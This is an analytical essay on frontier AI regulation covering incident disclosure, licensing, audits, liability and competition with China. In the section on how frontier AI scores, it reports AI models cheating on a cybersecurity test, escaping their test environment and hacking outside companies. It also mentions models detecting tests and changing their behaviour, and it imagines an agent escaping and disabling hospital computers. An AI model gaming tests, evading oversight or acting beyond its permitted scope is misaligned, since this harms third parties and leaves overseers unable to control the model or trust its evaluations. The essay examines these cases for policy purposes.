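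- **Outside expertise:** tobacco. The FDA had expert advice against menthol cigarettes, which are still on sale in most states.
- **Lasting attention:** social media. Eight years of scandals, hearings and trials have not produced a general privacy or safety law.
- **Low dependence:** medicines. Since 1992 the FDA has relied on company fees to pay many of its reviewers, and companies still need its approval.

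### What six cases cannot show

Lasting attention and low dependence each separate the two strictly regulated industries from tobacco and banking, but this could be luck. If a coin toss decided every score, a given condition would separate those four industries correctly one time in 16. With six conditions, there is a 32% chance that at least one would do so and about a 5% chance that two or more would. Two matches would therefore be fairly good evidence if the scorer didn't know the outcomes, but anyone who fills in this table knows them and can easily interpret ambiguous cases to fit them.

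All six industries were distrusted, so comparing them can't show what would have happened to a trusted one. The cases are also mostly American, and the European Union has regulated social media companies that Congress has not. An industry's outcome can change over time, too. Medicines had weak rules before 1938, and the rules for nuclear power began to loosen in 2024, so the scores depend on the years chosen.

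Researchers who compare governance systems for AI have the same difficulty. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements, including the FDA's rules for medical devices that use AI and the voluntary commitments of frontier companies. The voluntary commitments did worst, failing four of six standards. They are also the weakest in design and cover the most capable systems, and Rost acknowledges that six cases can't show whether the design or the capability explains the result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws lessons from tobacco and oil companies but warns that AI may not follow the same path.

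A fair test would start with a list of industries from several countries, including some that people trusted, chosen without regard to how the government treated them. Independent raters would score each industry as it stood at a fixed date, such as a year before a major vote, and the researchers would say in advance what result would prove them wrong. It would be hard to keep the raters from knowing the outcomes, because someone who knows enough about banking in 2009 to score it also knows what happened next.

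### How frontier AI scores

Frontier AI has had a visible incident with a clear culprit, but the harm was limited. In July 2026, OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test when they broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Anthropic also disclosed that month that its agents had hacked other companies during tests, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests* (The Jerusalem Post).

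The public might not hear about the next incident. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the hack, because the California and New York laws require a report only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said in an X post quoted by Booth that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and he blamed lobbying for the change.

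Even a frightening incident may not make the companies slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which each competitor compares going first with going second. A disaster would harm it about equally either way, so learning that the disaster would be worse doesn't change the comparison. A company that thinks it is safer than its rivals might speed up. The model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the company at fault suffers no more than the others. The second assumption would no longer hold if a law penalized the company at fault, so whether companies slow down depends more on the political response to an incident than on the fear it causes.

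Frontier AI comes closer to meeting the condition that lawmakers have proposals ready. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Department of Homeland Security would give the order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act and the Senate's draft would also let officials stop a model. The problem for AI is more like the one in children's online safety, where competing bills have kept Congress from passing one.

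It is too early to tell whether public attention to AI will last. In Navigator Research's polls, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities nearly doubled between August and October, when about as many chose AI as chose crime or taxes. But those were the last months of an election campaign, and nobody has had to enforce a federal AI law yet.

AI does badly on the other three conditions. Americans distrust the government's ability to regulate AI at least as much as they distrust the companies, few qualified experts are independent of the industry, and the government depends heavily on AI companies to stay ahead of China. Overall, AI looks more like banking than medicines. This suggests that a law would pass after a crisis and then be gradually weakened, though a resemblance to one industry is weak grounds for a forecast.

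### A distrusted regulator with few experts

The FDA earned its power by doing things people could see, such as recovering a poisonous medicine and refusing to approve thalidomide. The federal center that tests AI models has little chance to do the same. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes an office with no permanent head and $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some people think a closer link to the president could bring the center more money, but it would also give voters who distrust the president a reason to distrust the center.

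In June, a House committee approved a bill to give the center a basis in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Enacting the bill would make the center harder to abolish, but money alone can't quickly produce experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they picked.

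Experts also have weaker evidence than drug reviewers do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change quickly, and that people disagree more about what to measure than about the results of a drug trial. Rost compares AI testing with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Some models can also detect testing with up to 80% accuracy and change their behavior.

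*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers are quite optimistic about borrowing safety rules from nuclear power, medicines and aviation. One such rule would require the developer to show that a risk is below a set limit, rather than requiring the regulator to prove danger. This helps when experts are scarce, because the company produces most of the evidence. Someone independent still has to be able to judge the quality of that evidence.

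### Whether slowing down would help China

Opponents of strict rules argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them. This is their most powerful argument because it persuades even people who think AI is dangerous. Concern about Chinese competition also explains much of the government's dependence on American AI companies.

How much a rule would help China depends on what it delays. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead, and Chinese companies neither slow down nor learn from American models. If a review holds up each release by two months while the company trains its next model, the lead in released models shrinks to six months and stays there. But if a company must wait two months before using each model to build the next, the delays add up, and the lead is gone after four generations. Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would cause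 this second kind of delay. Incident reports, audits and better security need not cause much delay, so the argument about China is a weak objection to them. Better security might even preserve the lead by making models harder to steal.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and disputes that safety rules mean sacrificing progress. It argues that clear standards and fixed deadlines can shorten development, even for medicines. It also cites a model of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, including the United States and China, in which minimal regulation was never best for consumers and strict regulation became best when foreign competition was strong. These points help answer the claim that regulation always hurts an industry. But a benefit to consumers doesn't determine which country has the stronger military, which is what many officials worry about.

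An agreement with China would answer the argument more fully. Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey were among the most supportive of regulating AI, but they preferred national rules to international ones. Their government may not act on their views in any case.

### What distrust does to each tool

Distrust of the companies makes some kinds of regulation easier to adopt, but distrust of the government makes others harder to adopt or run.

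| Tool | Effect of distrust | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Easy to adopt, hard to run well | A distrusted company has a reason to make promises, but nobody outside can enforce them |
| Disclosure | Easier to adopt | It limits the companies without giving officials much power |
| Third-party audit | Easy to adopt, hard to run well | People like independent experts, but there are few of them and companies often choose them |
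| Licensing | Harder to adopt without a crisis, and hard to run well | Voters have to trust an agency to make difficult decisions |
| Liability | Easier to adopt | Courts already exist, and a jury can punish a company without a new agency |
| Moratorium | Easier for data centers, harder for frontier models | A town can refuse a building, but a national pause raises the question of China |

Disclosure is probably the easiest of these to improve, since a lower reporting threshold would cover an incident like the Hugging Face hack. A one-off audit is not enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

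Liability would work better with compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance already has experienced firms and well-tested regulation, so less would have to be built from scratch. Some researchers also want to copy nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible, requires insurance or government backing, and often caps what the operator pays. The cap might persuade insurers to cover AI, but it would make the judgment-proof problem worse.

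The current proposal closest to a moratorium would also need a powerful regulator. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats support. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for "advanced" AI and decide what counts as advanced. It would have complete access to companies' data centers and computer systems, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Someone who distrusts the government might want AI companies to stop but not want to give one official that much power.

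Wider incident reporting, audits by people the companies don't choose, and an emergency power to suspend a model therefore look achievable in the next few years. A general licensing system probably isn't achievable in that time unless something much worse than the Hugging Face hack happens first.

### A licensing agency after a serious incident

Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and disables the computers of 40 hospitals, and several patients die. Within months, Congress creates an agency that must approve every new frontier model.

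The agency first has to hire people. At an average of $250,000 per employee, the existing center's $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing, so Congress gives the agency $200 million. But many of the people who know how to test these models work for the companies, and voters who distrust the companies want a ban on hiring recent employees. If 300 of the 400 best candidates worked at a frontier company in the past two years, a two-year ban would leave only 100. Without the ban, critics would call the agency captured before it had made a decision.

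The staff could save time by not reviewing every small update. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices agree in advance on which changes they may make without a new review. Rost considers this one of the best features of the FDA's system. Such agreements would be harder for general-purpose models, because a small change in training can have unexpected effects.

The agency also needs access to models before their release. OpenAI was still testing its models when they hacked Hugging Face, and an employee told Booth that the company did not monitor its testing system by default. An agency that saw only finished products would have missed the danger. The agency's inspectors need to see internal models, security records and training data, and need the power to demand them if a company refuses. Much of this material would have to stay secret, so the public would need to trust the agency's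 findings without seeing all the evidence.

When the agency first refuses to approve a model, the company may well be right that the model is safe. Suppose the agency reviews 20 models a year and one of them is dangerous. Its tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. On average it would flag 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about 70% of its refusals would be mistakes. Those mistakes might still be worth making if a dangerous model could kill thousands of people.

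If the agency blocked a model, the company would probably sue, as the Senate's draft bill would allow. If the law made the agency prove that the model was dangerous, the company might win just because the tests were inconclusive. If the law instead made the company prove that the model was safe, the agency could refuse approval for lack of evidence, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. Who has the burden of proof might therefore matter more than the size of the agency's budget.

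The political response would be harder for an AI agency to survive than the lawsuit. The company's customers would complain, investors would lose money, and a Chinese company might release a similar model the same month. Kelsey became a hero because Americans could see what she had prevented. Thalidomide was sold in other countries and harmed more than 10,000 babies, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). An AI agency would have no such proof unless someone released a similar model abroad and it caused a disaster there.

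A president under pressure could replace the agency's head with someone more accommodating. The existing center gained and lost a director within days in April 2026. Congress could protect the head from dismissal, if the courts allowed it, and require the agency to publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could. The agency would also have a better chance if its first refusal came while people still remembered the hospitals. Five years later, the agency would have to rely on its reputation, and by then it might have approved every model it had reviewed.

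### Badly aimed rules, or none

Some people who fear AI disasters might still prefer not to rely on public distrust. Voters who are angry at AI companies for many reasons may accept any rule that hurts those companies, whether or not it makes AI safer, and the data center bans are the clearest example. When Navigator Research asked people for their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, a category that combined scams and cyberattacks with weapons and threats to humanity. The economy and the effect on society each drew 35%. A politician could address most of these concerns without doing anything about frontier models.

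The usual reply is that trusted industries seldom get strict rules. When most people admired drug companies, few legislators wanted to spend time on drug testing. Distrust gives politicians a reason to act, and experts can then improve the legislation, as they did when they added their own provisions to the 1962 drug law.

This reply is plausible, but the six industries can't confirm it because the public distrusted all of them. The European Union's AI Act is evidence against it, since distrust of frontier AI companies did not prompt that law. Distrust may therefore be more necessary in Congress, where a bill has more chances to fail, than in Brussels. Legislators are also most likely to pass badly aimed rules when they have no good proposal available. Several detailed AI bills already exist, so the more immediate danger is that Congress will pass something easier, such as a law on electricity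 costs, and then turn to other issues.
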